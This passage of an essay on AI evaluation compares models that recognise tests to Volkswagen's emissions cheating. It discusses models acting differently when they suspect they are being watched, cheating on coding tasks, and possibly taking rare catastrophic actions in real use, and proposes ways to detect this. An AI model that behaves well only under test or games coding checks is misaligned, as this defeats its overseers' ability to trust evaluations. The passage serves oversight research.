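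Realistic tests also don't stop a model from mistaking real use for a test. GPT-5.2's detector mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. This would do no harm if the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but it could if the model becomes reckless. More realistic tests might make this mistake more common if the model learns from them that convincing surroundings are often fake.

Testers can borrow the emissions investigators' method of changing the cues while keeping the task the same. They could give a model the same coding problem once as an exam question and once as a colleague's request, then compare how often it cheats. If the rates differ, the format affects the model's behaviour, but if they match, either the model ignores the format or it recognises both versions as tests.

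The West Virginia researchers avoided that ambiguity by measuring the cars' emissions on real roads. Monitoring a model in real use also avoids it for behaviour that is common enough to observe, but is much less suitable for rare, catastrophic actions. The Volkswagens emitted too much on almost every trip, so a few weeks of driving exposed the problem, but a model might behave well in millions of real conversations before it has an opportunity to take a catastrophic action.
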